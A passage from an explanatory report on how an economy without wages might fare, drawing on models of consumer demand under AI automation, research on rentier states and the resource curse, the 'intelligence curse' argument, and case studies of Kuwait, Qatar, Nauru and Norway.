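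He also warns against judging people's welfare by growth. Suppose the owners on the island developed a taste for ever larger boats. The machines would run at full capacity and output would rise sharply, but the workers would still have no fish. A collapse in demand would show up in the GDP figures and hurt the owners' businesses, while this outcome would look like a boom. In either case, a dividend that paid for 10 fish and 10 coconuts for each worker would solve the problem. It would add 2,000 units to daily output, well within what the machines can make.

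### Why the number of buyers matters

Most modern goods, unlike fish and coconuts, have to be designed, and their makers need many customers to share that cost. Suppose a phone costs $10 million to design and $100 to make, and sells for $200. Its maker needs 100,000 buyers to break even, so the phone is profitable if 120,000 households can afford it. If 40,000 of them then lose their incomes, the other 80,000 can still pay $200, but the maker would have to charge $225 to cover its costs. Anyone who can't pay the extra $25 can no longer buy the phone, even though their own income hasn't changed. It doesn't help if the lost income goes to a few rich people, because each of them wants only one or two phones.

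*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy in which people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, and take one of each until their money runs out. A factory can make a good more cheaply than craftsmen can, but it needs a skilled staff however many customers it has. The staff's pay is a fixed cost, and it also makes them the middle class that buys the more luxurious goods. Replacing them with AI removes the fixed cost, but it also removes their demand for those goods.

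Suppose every worker earns $80 for unskilled labour and skilled workers earn another $40. Each good sells for $10 and costs a factory $6 to make. Before AI, skilled workers buy 12 goods and the rest buy eight. Once AI replaces skilled labour, everyone buys eight. The owners who make the first eight goods are better off, since they keep all their customers and no longer pay for skilled labour. The owners who make the other four lose their mass market.

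A basic income can restore some of the lost demand. If the government takes half of all profits and shares them out, each worker receives $20 and buys ten goods. The maker of the tenth good now earns $2 per worker after tax instead of nothing, so he favours the tax. The makers of the first eight earn $2 instead of $4, so they oppose it. If a single owner of a luxury business set policy, he would choose a tax just high enough for people to afford his product. If the government could not collect that much, he would rather block AI to preserve skilled jobs. But if all the owners lobby, the policy that maximises their combined profits wins, and once AI has arrived, that policy is no redistribution.

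This is a serious objection to the popular idea that firms will support a basic income because they need customers. In the example, owners as a group pay $20 per worker in tax but earn only $8 more in pre-tax profit, because the extra goods cost money to make. Their combined profit falls by 38%, from $32 to $20 per worker. The model still relies on unskilled workers and gives owners all the political power. The conflict would also become milder as production became cheaper. If each good cost $1 to make instead of $6, nearly all the money owners paid in tax would come back to them as profit. Their combined profit would then fall by only about 9%, although the makers of necessities would still lose half of theirs.

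## Statistical studies of governments that live on resource revenue

If the owners of an automated economy would lose by paying for other people's purchases, people without wages would need a government to tax the owners and pass the money on to them. Several governments already get much of their revenue from oil rather than from taxing people's work. Researchers have studied these governments to see whether a state serves its people less well when it does not depend on their taxes.

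### Why a state might neglect people it does not tax

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, firms or governments. A rent is income beyond the cost of producing something, such as the $60 left over when a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and sells for $70. Hazem Beblawi, who edited a 1987 book on rentier states with Giacomo Luciani, narrowed the definition by requiring that the rents come from abroad and go directly to the state, and that only a few people take part in earning them while most people distribute or use them.

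Mahdavy and Beblawi both argued that a government that lives on resource revenue does not need to raise taxes (recounted in Ross 2013, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). They argued that it is therefore less accountable to its citizens and less likely to spend in ways that develop the economy.

This conclusion does not follow from revenue alone. Suppose a year of school costs the state $1,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by $5,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $1,500. Finding oil does not change these amounts, so a government that cared only about revenue would fund the school with or without oil. The theory needs another reason for neglect. Taxpayers may demand a say in how the government spends their money, and rulers with oil can avoid this by not taxing them. Educated citizens may also threaten an autocrat.

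The theory also doesn't settle whether people end up poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog point out that some scholars expect oil-rich rulers to buy loyalty with generous welfare, while others expect them to keep the money. Both happen. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, but Oman built public services and most people in Equatorial Guinea stayed poor. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt.

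### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn of an "intelligence curse", in which AI gives states and firms incentives similar to those of governments that live on resource revenue. In their account, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology firms offer high salaries and free meals because they need programmers. Drago and Laine expect both to stop investing in people once AI does the work better and more cheaply.

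In the school example, the pupil's extra earnings would fall from $5,000 to nothing, and the treasury would lose the full $1,000. That is a stronger reason for neglect than oil gives, because an oil state could still profit from educating people. Drago and Laine also expect AI to be worse than oil, but because it keeps improving, doesn't run out, and could replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs.

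Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

### Comparing countries with one another

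Ross's review of the research reports that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. Other minerals mostly lack these effects, although diamonds from riverbeds have also been associated with civil war.

Ross studied the 114 countries that were autocracies in 1960, or at independence if that came later. Those with more oil income per head tended to spend less of the period up to 2006 as democracies, and none with a high oil and gas income became a lasting democracy. He also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

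One study of corruption used records of deposits in tax havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands. When oil and gas rents rose in an autocracy, its citizens' deposits in the havens also rose, but the researchers found no such rise for democracies. They estimated that at least 8% of the rents in autocracies ended up in accounts in these havens.

Oil on land is robustly linked with civil war, especially in regions that are poor or home to marginalised ethnic groups, but oil under the sea is not. The risk rises and then falls as the amount of oil per head increases. Countries with as much as Nigeria or Iran are in more danger than those with as much as Saudi Arabia, perhaps because very rich governments can pay off potential rebels and afford strong security forces. A state that collected most of the income from a very productive automated economy might keep the peace in the same way,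 and that peace would not show that its people were well off.

How researchers measure oil wealth can create a false link between oil and conflict. Many early studies used oil exports as a share of GDP. The United States produces more oil per person than Nigeria but exports less, because Americans can afford to use it themselves. A poor country therefore looks more dependent on oil because it is poor, and poor countries have more coups and civil wars for many other reasons. Later studies often use the value of oil produced per person instead.

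### Comparing countries with their own past

Even with a better measure of oil, the main difficulty is that oil states differ from other countries in history, geography and culture. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that comparisons between countries assume Venezuela would have developed like Denmark had it never found oil. They instead compare each country with its own past.

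To judge how oil affects democracy, we need to compare the change in an oil state's score with the change in a similar country that found no oil. Suppose an oil state scored 20 before its first well and scores 30 now, on a scale from 0 for complete autocracy to 100 for complete democracy. If a similar neighbour without oil also went from 20 to 30, oil made no difference. If the neighbour went from 20 to 50, oil left the state's score 20 points lower than it would have been. Comparing only current scores can be misleading. If another country without oil scores 90 now, the comparison suggests that oil lowered the oil state's score by 60 points, because it ignores the low score the state had before it found oil.

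Haber and Menaldo compared Venezuela with its neighbour Colombia. The two had been one country until 1830, and both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. Haber and Menaldo also compared oil states with the trend in their region. They measured dependence by the share of government revenue that came from oil or minerals, which fits the rentier argument better than exports do and is also the closest match to Drago and Laine's warning about AI. They found that this dependence had no general effect on democracy in either direction, though they accept that oil money has kept particular dictators in power.

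In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross argued that this approach hides an effect that began only recently. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the profits themselves. In simplified form, the two sides disagree about the last term of this equation:

Dᵢₜ = aᵢ + yₜ + b × Oilᵢₜ + c × Oilᵢₜ × Lateₜ

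Here D is the democracy score of country i in year t, a covers everything about the country that stays the same, and y covers worldwide changes in a given year. Late is 1 from about 1980 onwards and 0 before. Haber and Menaldo left out the last term, so they assumed that oil had the same effect in 1920 as in 1990. Suppose oil had no effect for 80 years and then lowered a country's score by 20 points for the next 20 years. The average drop over the century would be only 4 points, which would be easy to miss among other upheavals. When Andersen and Ross added the last term to Haber and Menaldo's own data, the harmful effect of oil reappeared.

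Ross took part in this dispute, so his review is not neutral. Still, other studies that compare countries with their own past agree with him, and the evidence favours a real effect on autocracies since about 1980. The evidence on the cause is weaker, because although the timing fits nationalisation, other things changed in those years too, and adding a term for the period doesn't separate their effects from that of nationalisation.

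The finding also concerns who governs, not people's living standards. Ross cites a study by Kevin Morrison in which non-tax revenue was associated with higher social spending in autocracies and lower taxes on elites in democracies. An oil-funded autocrat might therefore maintain people's purchasing power while denying them any control over whether it continues.

### Where the money goes

Comparing municipalities within one country can show more directly how governments use the money, because the municipalities share the same laws and national history. Caselli and Michaels (2009), in *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil. Those with more oil received larger royalties from Petrobras, the national oil company, and reported spending more on a range of services.

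Surveys of residents showed that social transfers, public services, infrastructure and household income rose less than the reported spending implied, if they rose at all. Where oil output was very large, the media and the federal police also reported more alleged crimes linked to mayors. In *The oil curse*, Blattman (2010) notes that oil revenue was associated with larger houses for municipal workers, but not for other residents. A budgeted transfer adds to market demand from its intended recipients only if it reaches them.

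The Brazilian evidence does not yet show that oil money is worse than tax money, because Brazilian mayors may waste both equally. Testing this requires comparing the two sources in the same kind of place, as *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) does for 969 Colombian municipalities.

A municipality that raises taxes may already be improving in other ways, so Martínez needed changes in revenue that local governments did not choose. For taxes, he used revisions to the land register, which lists the value of each property. A national agency revises it one municipality at a time, on average more than 11 years after the last revision, and property tax revenue then jumps by about 25%. Of the 30 local characteristics he checked, such as migration, crime and election results, only one changed with the timing of these revisions. For oil, he used the world price, which Colombia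 is too small to influence. When the price rises, municipalities that already produced oil receive more royalties.

The table gives the effect of an extra 10,000 pesos per resident, worth about $4 at the time.

| Outcome | Extra property tax | Extra oil royalties |
|---|---|---|
| School enrolment | Up 1.4% | Close to zero |
| Water quality index | 14% better | Close to zero |
| Number of schools | 1.4 more | 0.007 more |
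| Chance that the mayor faces prosecution | Appears to fall, but very uncertain | Up 1 percentage point |
| Chance of a protest about public services | Up 1 point, but uncertain | Slightly down, but uncertain |

The law gave royalties an advantage in this comparison, because municipalities had to spend at least 75% of them on education, health and water until they met set targets, but could spend most of their property tax revenue as they liked. They did spend the royalties, mostly on construction and equipment, but services barely improved. In one misconduct case, a mayor provided spa treatments for city hall staff. In another, the government of Arauca lost about $5 million in royalties that it had handed to an informal firm, which then went bankrupt.

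Martínez also tested other explanations. Oil prices affect guerrilla activity as well as royalties, but royalties had almost no effect even in municipalities without guerrillas. Extra property tax improved services in oil towns about as much as it did elsewhere, so the oil towns were not just worse at using money. Neither kind of revenue reduced infant mortality.

The difference between the effects of taxes and royalties is statistically significant for enrolment and, less firmly, for water quality, but not for prosecutions or protests. The study therefore shows that the source of the money mattered, but not that voters' scrutiny was the reason. It also measures the effect of small increases in revenue in municipalities that already relied on outside money. The average municipality received 63% of its revenue from the central government and only 13% from local taxes.

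The pattern does not hold everywhere. Martínez cites research finding that, in Norwegian municipalities, income from hydroelectric power reduced the efficiency of public spending less than other revenue increases did.

### Whether people watch money they have paid

Voters might scrutinise taxes more closely than royalties for two reasons. They can see from their tax bills that the government has more money, but they would have to follow oil prices and output to know how much it received in royalties. They may also resent losing their own money and demand something in return.

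*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) describes an experiment with 1,863 people in the Indonesian district of Blora. As part of a public awareness campaign, Paler varied whether people experienced the government's revenue as taxes or as a windfall, and what information they received. Ross reports that the tax version led people to monitor officials more, while the windfall version did not. According to Martínez, people in this experiment and a similar one were also more willing to give something up to punish a government that misused taxes, even when everyone had the same information, which suggests that resentment matters as well as knowledge.

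Other researchers reran Paler's analysis with her data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims at least approximately, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. This confirms most of the calculations but doesn't show that people elsewhere would respond the same way. The experiment also measured what citizens did, so it doesn't show that officials would have governed better as a result.

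The implications for an economy without wages depend on which part of the rentier argument is right. If governments serve people because they need the money people earn, only paid work will preserve that incentive. If they serve people because taxpayers watch what they do, a tax that people notice might have some of the same effect, even if they paid it out of unearned income. The consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood discuss, for example, would fall on people who live on transfers. But handing back part of a government payment may not feel like losing one's own money, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

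### Whether windfalls replace taxes

Rentier theory also predicts that governments with a windfall will tax less, but the evidence is mixed. In 2012, Colombia changed its royalty rules so that some municipalities received more and others less. In *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón (2025) found that municipalities that lost royalties collected taxes more actively, though not enough to make up the loss. Those that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total income did not change.

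In Indonesia, by contrast, districts that received resource windfalls after a 1999 reform spent more without lowering local taxes, according to *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior*. Good administration may explain some of the difference. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023), a study of 1,078 Colombian municipalities, found that those with efficient administrations kept up their tax collection efforts despite receiving royalties.

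*The Effectiveness of Natural Resources Funds* (Ome, Giles Alvarez and colleagues, January 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank study, tests whether a savings fund can restrain spending. From 1995, Colombia required some municipalities to save part of their oil royalties when these rose above a threshold and let them withdraw money when royalties fell. Other municipalities with comparable royalties were outside the fund, and no municipality could choose whether to join. The study compares the two groups between 2000 and 2010, again using changes in world prices.

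Outside the fund, a 1% increase in royalty revenue raised spending on buildings, equipment and other fixed capital by 0.2%. Membership of the fund cancelled this effect. Neither royalties nor membership changed tax revenue or running costs. The 2012 reform had different effects, perhaps because it changed who was entitled to royalties, whereas a rise in the oil price may not last.

The legal rule therefore held back spending by governments that had to follow it. The study measured only public finances, so it does not show whether residents were better off. The rule also constrained the municipalities more than it constrained the national legislature. After oil prices rose in 2000, a new law let municipalities make extra withdrawals to pay off debt, and in 2012 another began to wind the fund down. A fund that saved AI revenue for people without wages would face the same risk of lawmakers loosening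 its rules or closing it, and those people would each have more to lose.

Better rules may also improve how governments spend the money. Research on Colombia's 2012 reform, cited by Ome and colleagues, found that higher oil prices mostly increased public investment in producing areas, with priority for education, health and water. This suggests that the waste Martínez found is not inevitable, though his results also show that more investment need not mean better services.

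### How far AI resembles oil

When Drago first published his argument, one reader objected that AI firms have nothing like an oil deposit to live off. An oil field keeps its value whatever its owner does, whereas an AI firm has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition pushed the price of AI services down to their cost, AI firms would earn no rents to tax.

However, the income might only move to the owners of scarce inputs such as chips, as in Davidson's argument about AI wages, and a government could tax it there. Drago worries about the incentive created by a tax base that contains no human work, and competition between AI firms would not bring human work back into it. He told another reader that his claim was about incentives and did not require AI to behave literally like a resource. The reader who raised the objection was not reassured by it either, because firms that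 must spend everything on competing would have little money left for people.

Another difference is that oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so they can neglect their own people without losing customers. AI firms that sold to the public could not do this, although in Saint-Paul's model owners as a group still did better without transfers. Drago and Laine expect much of the economy to sell to other firms, governments and the very rich.

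Taxing AI firms might also restore some of the bargaining that rentier states lack. In a rentier state, as Beblawi defines it, rents go directly to the state, whereas a government that taxes private companies has to negotiate with them, and they can demand reliable courts and honest administration in return. Ross cites a study of five oil-rich former Soviet states by Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry, and that tax and budget institutions were likely to be stronger where private companies dominated it.

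But those companies would bargain for their own interests. In Colombia, the people who paid the extra property tax lived in the municipality and used its schools and water. The owners of AI firms might want low taxes and cheap electricity, and have little use for public schools. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed its AI firms to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that did not.

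The history of oil nationalisation suggests a further risk in funding transfers from AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to entrench autocrats when governments started to collect the profits themselves. A government that funds everyone's income from AI would also have to collect a large part of the profits. Giving people shares instead, as in some of the schemes that Trammell and Ho compare, would lessen this risk.

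Oil states also need some workers and soldiers. Even a dictator who doesn't need his people's taxes has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Eibl and Hertog use such fears to explain why some oil monarchies are generous. Drago and Laine reply that rulers who share money under threat can stop once the threat has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts hopeless. If they are right, oil states are a lenient test, because their people still have some leverage.

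The comparison may also be too harsh because, as one of Drago's readers pointed out, many of the states that failed their people were poor and badly governed before they found oil. Taking away schools and incomes that people already have is harder than keeping people poor, because it could provoke mass unrest. Another reader argued that if machines made a comfortable life very cheap, a few generous, powerful people could provide it for everyone. Both arguments are plausible, but under the second, people's purchasing power would depend on charity.

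The most hopeful evidence comes from countries that were already democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. They see Norway as proof that good government can overcome the resource curse, though they doubt that many countries could copy it. Ross finds the research on democracies divided, partly because few of them are oil-rich. He also describes five studies of states and municipalities in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, all of which found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office. In one of the Brazilian studies, a 10% rise in transfers from the federal government was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found.

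A reader of Drago's essay agreed that voters in a healthy democracy could prevent the intelligence curse, but argued that democracy depends on ordinary people being economically and militarily important. Norway's example can't show whether this is true, because Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army.

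## Case studies of societies whose citizens live on resource income

Norway depends on its citizens' work, but some resource-rich countries have depended on it much less. In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work and citizens live largely on oil and gas income. The people of Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 inhabitants in its boom years, lived on income from phosphate, a rock used to make fertiliser. In all three countries, many citizens had money to spend without having made anything that others bought.

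### Kuwait and Qatar

Gulf governments share oil income mainly by hiring citizens. The political scientist Michael Herb, in *The Wages of Oil*, lists what the citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates get from the state: free health care, free education through university, marriage grants, cheap electricity and water, and housing grants or interest-free loans. Little of this is cash. The state distributes cash by giving citizens government jobs or topping up their pay in private firms.

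About 80% of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, according to the IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Government jobs pay 40 to 60% more than comparable private ones, for shorter hours, and promotion depends more on length of service than on performance. The wage bill exceeds 31% of GDP.

A salary like this is partly a wage and partly a transfer. Suppose an official does work that a private firm would pay 1,000 dinars for, and the state pays 1,500. The extra 500 dinars is a transfer of oil money. If the ministry would run just as well without the official, the whole 1,500 is a transfer. Either way, the official has to hold the job to get the money.

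About 523,000 Kuwaitis were outside the labour force in 2026, including some 186,000 retired people with an income, according to Al-Anba's *901,800 Citizens and Residents Outside the Labour Force* (2026). That is more than the 493,400 in the workforce at the end of 2025.

Kuwaitis made up 15% of the country's 3.2 million workers at that time. Arab Times' *Kuwait Private Sector Employs 96% Expatriates* (2026) puts their share at 21%, but that figure excludes 761,000 domestic workers. In Qatar, citizens made up less than 6% of the 2.24 million workers in 2024, according to labour survey figures in *Qatar*, by the Gulf migration research programme GLMM. Seven in ten working Qataris were in government departments. Private firms employed about 170 foreigners for every Qatari, and none of the country's 169,000 domestic workers was Qatari.

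### The people who do the work

Excluding domestic workers, Kuwaitis earn an average of 1,567 dinars a month and foreigners 344, according to The Times Kuwait. If Kuwaitis are 21% of these workers, they receive about 55% of the pay. The average Kuwaiti salary can buy as much as four or five foreign ones, not counting the subsidies and free services that go mainly to citizens. Foreign workers also send part of their pay home, which adds to demand in other countries rather than in Kuwait.

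The gap in Qatar was wider still in 2016. Qatari men earned an average of 35,173 riyals a month for a 40-hour week, while foreign men earned 6,950 for a 51-hour week, according to GLMM's earlier *Qatar* figures. Qatari men therefore earned more than six times as much per hour. Qatar has since set a monthly minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) for workers of all nationalities, plus 800 for food and housing if the employer doesn't provide them, according to the Catalan trade agency ACCIÓ.

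Businesses still have reason to serve these workers despite their low pay. There were about 19 foreign workers for every Qatari in 2016, so together they earned more than Qataris did, which made it worthwhile for shopkeepers to stock cheap food and phones for them. But each has little purchasing power, and their right to stay generally depends on having a job or a relative who has one. According to official records in GLMM's *Kuwait*, the number of foreigners employed in Kuwait fell by 17% during the pandemic, between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, while the number of Kuwaitis employed rose by 9%.

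For a Kuwaiti or Qatari citizen, the economy already resembles an automated one, since other people do most of the work and citizens have a claim on the income. But the workers' welfare counts too. When we include them, the Gulf states are very unequal wage economies, and we can learn little from them about how people fare when nobody works.

### What Kuwaitis can and can't buy

Kuwaitis buy a lot of other people's labour. The country has about one domestic worker for every two citizens, although some work for foreign families. This fits Imas's argument that rich people keep paying for human work, but the pay is poor because millions of people from poorer countries are willing to come. Noria Research describes the arrangement as exploitation funded by oil revenue. If human services survived automation on similar terms, demand alone would not give workers a good income.

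Kuwaitis also use a lot of electricity, because the state sells it to them far below cost. Suppose a unit costs 10 cents to produce and a household pays 1 cent. The household will use any unit worth at least a cent to it, so its purchases no longer show that it values the electricity at 10 cents a unit. If it uses 5,000 units a month, the state pays $450 of the cost. If the state instead charged the full price and gave the household that $450 in cash, the household could still afford all 5,000 units, but it would probably use fewer and spend the difference on something it valued more.

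Energy subsidies cost Kuwait about 7% of GDP in 2024. The IMF notes that households using more electricity receive more of the subsidy. A household in a large air-conditioned villa therefore gets more help than one in a small house, whereas a flat cash payment would give both the same amount. The state also subsidises basic foods, which citizens buy with ration cards (Arab Times, *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles*, 2026).

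Over 105,000 Kuwaiti families are waiting for the government to allocate them a home. Many have good incomes, but the rules stop builders from responding to their demand. The state owns about 95% of the land, largely bars private developers from building homes for sale to citizens, and has not allowed banks to offer mortgages, though a new law is due to change that. Much the same could happen in an automated economy if a government or a few owners controlled the land.

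Schooling in Kuwait is free, and about a third of working Kuwaitis have a university degree. Yet the IMF finds that the country's education and quality of government lag behind those of other Gulf states and of countries with similar incomes. The promise of a secure government job may contribute to this, because it gives students less reason to learn skills that a private employer would pay for.

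### How secure the income is

Kuwait's wealth fund held about 640% of GDP at the end of 2025. The fund should protect citizens against a fall in oil income, but they have little control over how the state uses it. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Qatar held one election for its legislative council, in 2021, and returned to an appointed council after a referendum in 2024. Foreign workers can't vote in national elections in either country.

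Kuwait's budget deficit reached 7.1 billion dinars in the year to March 2026, or 30% of spending, according to Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). The official accounts overstate the shortfall because they exclude the wealth fund's earnings. Including those earnings and the oil company's profits, the IMF estimated a surplus of 27% of GDP for 2025.

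War in the region then disrupted oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz. The World Bank forecast that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 6.4% in 2026, although by November several indicators were back at or near their pre-war levels, according to a National Bank of Kuwait report in Al-Anba. In September the emir decreed that the treasury could borrow from the Future Generations Fund, which holds national savings for later generations. The decree sets strict caps, according to MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026), but there was no elected body to vote on lifting the ban.

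### Nauru

Australia, Britain and New Zealand controlled Nauru's phosphate for most of the half-century before independence in 1968. They priced it well below the world average to help their own farmers, and more than 35 million tons had left the island by the time they gave up control, according to The Cove, an Australian army website. Nauru then took over the industry, and within a few years it had the second-highest GDP per head in the world, after Saudi Arabia, according to *From Riches to Rags* by the economist Helen Hughes.

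In Nauru, landowners received mining royalties, the government provided jobs and free services, and nobody paid income tax. Royalties averaged $20,000 a year per person, according to Down To Earth's *From riches to rags*. Workers from other Pacific islands and China did much of the mining.

Imported tinned food became the staple diet in Nauru. The mining that gave Nauruans their income had also removed some of their other food options, as it had left four-fifths of the island uninhabitable and little would grow on much of the land. Revealed preference always depends on the options available, so sales of tinned food showed only what Nauruans preferred among the foods they could still get, not whether they liked it better than fresh fish and fruit.

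Because the government knew that the phosphate would run out, it put part of the income into a trust, which The Cove reports was worth over A$1.7 billion. That was about A$170,000 for each of 10,000 people. At a return of 3% a year after inflation, the trust would have paid each person A$5,100 a year indefinitely. This was a useful income but far less than Nauruans were used to, so they would have had to cut their spending even if the trust's managers had made no mistakes.

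Nauru made many bad investments, and one of the smaller ones was $2 million in a London musical that flopped. When phosphate prices began to fall in the late 1980s, the government drew on its savings instead of cutting its spending to match. By 2004, public servants had gone unpaid for more than five months and food was running short, Gregory reported in the New Zealand Herald. The finance minister said that Nauru depended on imported food and could not return to growing its own, so people went short when they could no longer pay for imports.

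Hughes mainly blames a disregard for basic economics and unsuitable political institutions, though she adds that outsiders preyed on the island. The political scientist Peter Dauvergne, in *A Dark History of the World’s Smallest Island Nation*, puts more of the blame on colonial mismanagement, along with greed and incompetence. Both explanations can be right, because colonial governments took much of the phosphate cheaply and left ruined land, while Nauru's own governments lost most of the money in the trust.

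Some Nauruans kept private fortunes while public services decayed. Hughes describes the country's health problems as appalling, and the head of the Pacific Islands Forum, a regional organisation, said in 2004 that Nauru lacked the health and education services it needed. Nauruans could vote throughout this period and often replaced their leaders, but elections did not save the trust.

### Norway

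Norway's fund was worth about 490% of mainland GDP in 2024, according to the IMF's *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework* (2025). Mainland GDP leaves out oil and gas, whereas the figure for Kuwait compares its fund with the whole economy. Kuwait's fund is therefore larger relative to its economy, so fund size can't explain why the two countries are so different.

Norwegian governments try to spend no more of the fund each year than it is likely to earn after inflation. They assumed a return of 4% when they adopted this guideline in 2001 and lowered the assumption to 3% from the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. For 2026 the government plans to spend 2.7% of the fund, equal to 12.6% of mainland GDP in a normal year, according to *The Revised National Budget*.

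This money goes into the general budget and helps pay for hospitals, local services and the National Insurance Scheme. The scheme supports people who are ill or retired and accounts for about a third of the national budget. Total public spending came to 61% of mainland GDP in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*, so the fund covers roughly a fifth of public spending. Taxes cover most of the rest.

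Most Norwegian adults work, and registered unemployment is about 2%, according to the Norwegian Government's *The National Budget 2026*. Shops and builders therefore sell mainly to people who live on wages, as they do in other rich countries. Norwegians also fare well. In a review for the OECD, Blöchliger reports that social and economic background affects health and education less in Norway than in most member countries.

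He also sees risks in the fund, which pays for a growing share of public spending and could suddenly lose value. If it lost 30% and the government kept withdrawing 2.7%, the budget would lose the equivalent of nearly 4% of mainland GDP. Voters who rely on public services might prefer to take more from the fund, as Nauru did, though Norway could also raise taxes on its large working population.

### Diabetes and life satisfaction

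Diabetes is one of the few health measures we can compare across all four countries. The figures below, from the International Diabetes Federation's *IDF Atlas 11th Edition 2025 Global Factsheet* (2025), are for people aged 20 to 79 in 2024 and are adjusted for age.

| Country | Adults with diabetes | Large resource income per citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 31.4% | No |
| Kuwait | 25.6% | Yes |
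| Samoa | 25.4% | No |
| Qatar | 24.6% (extrapolated) | Yes |
| Egypt | 22.4% | No |
| Nauru | 21.8% (extrapolated) | In the past |
| Norway | 4.8% | Yes |

The high diabetes rates in Kuwait, Qatar and Nauru are less likely to come from unearned income than from a change that has reached many countries, in which people eat more processed food and sugar and move around less. Samoa had no phosphate boom, yet its rate is higher than the estimate for Nauru. Pakistan is poor and has the highest rate in the table. Newly rich countries often go through this change, but Samoa and Pakistan are evidence that a country doesn't have to become rich first.

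Money may still speed up the change. Yemen, the poorest country on the Arabian Peninsula, has a diabetes rate of 5.5%, compared with 17% in Oman and 23.1% in Saudi Arabia. Egypt doesn't fit this pattern, since it is much poorer than Oman but has more diabetes.

The figures also cover all residents, not just citizens, and most adults in Kuwait and Qatar are foreigners, many from countries with high rates of their own. The federation estimated the rates for Qatar and Nauru from those of similar countries, so they are not evidence of what gas or phosphate income did there. The figure for Kuwait is better evidence, and it suggests that well-stocked shops, free health care and high incomes for citizens can exist alongside widespread illness.

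Kuwait was far behind Norway on health and political freedom but close to it on life satisfaction, which one account of welfare uses as its measure. In the World Happiness Report for 2024, residents of Norway rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, seventh in the world, and residents of Kuwait rated theirs at 7.0, thirteenth in the world. The ranking did not include Qatar or Nauru.

### Why the countries fared differently

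Norway was a democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969. Nauru was already earning phosphate income when it became independent, and few of its people had experience of running a state. The ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar held power before oil and used the income to keep it. Each country's earlier institutions therefore fit its outcome well, but with so few cases we can't separate their effect from that of other advantages, such as the skilled workforce and varied economy Norway had before oil.

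Giving citizens a vote may not lead a government to spend resource income wisely. In *A Nation of Bureaucrats*, Herb (2009) points out that Kuwaitis have little immediate stake in the success of private firms, which employ few of them and pay little tax. He argues that Kuwait's parliament gave them more influence over economic policy than people in the United Arab Emirates had, and that this helps explain why the Emirates built a larger non-oil economy. Kuwaitis reasonably used their votes to protect their incomes. People living on transfers in an automated economy might likewise vote for larger payments today over investment that would fund later ones.

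Oil income per citizen explains some of the differences within the Gulf. Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have less of it, and Hertog (2023) notes in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* that young people there can no longer count on the government jobs their parents had and have to compete with low-paid migrants for private work. Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates can still afford to hire citizens, but he expects them to face similar problems eventually.

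Sharing income through jobs leaves out young people who start looking for work after the hiring stops. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, describes them as a new social class with its own political interests. Kuwait shows signs of the same division. According to the World Bank, its unemployment rate in 2025 was 2.2% overall, but 15.1% among young people and nearly 30% among young women. Nauru was one of the richest countries in the world per person and still ran out of money, so income per citizen cannot explain what happened there.

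The form of the payments also matters, because subsidies encourage waste and government jobs keep people in work that may not need doing. An equal cash payment, such as Alaska's dividend, would avoid both problems. But cash would not have protected Nauruans, whose royalties stopped when the phosphate ran low, and it would not get houses built for Kuwaitis while the state controls the land.

Finally, Norwegians still work, and their work pays for most of their government. This may keep their schools and hospitals good, because the state needs healthy and skilled taxpayers. Or the causation could run the other way, with good schools and child care making it easier to work. Qatar also plans to raise the share of Qataris in the workforce, from 54% to 58% by 2030, according to the Government Communications Office's *Ministry of Labour unveils National Strategy for Effective Workforce 2024-2030*.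 More of them would work in private firms, so their pay would depend more on what they produce. If the plan succeeds, we may learn more about whether work itself makes the difference.

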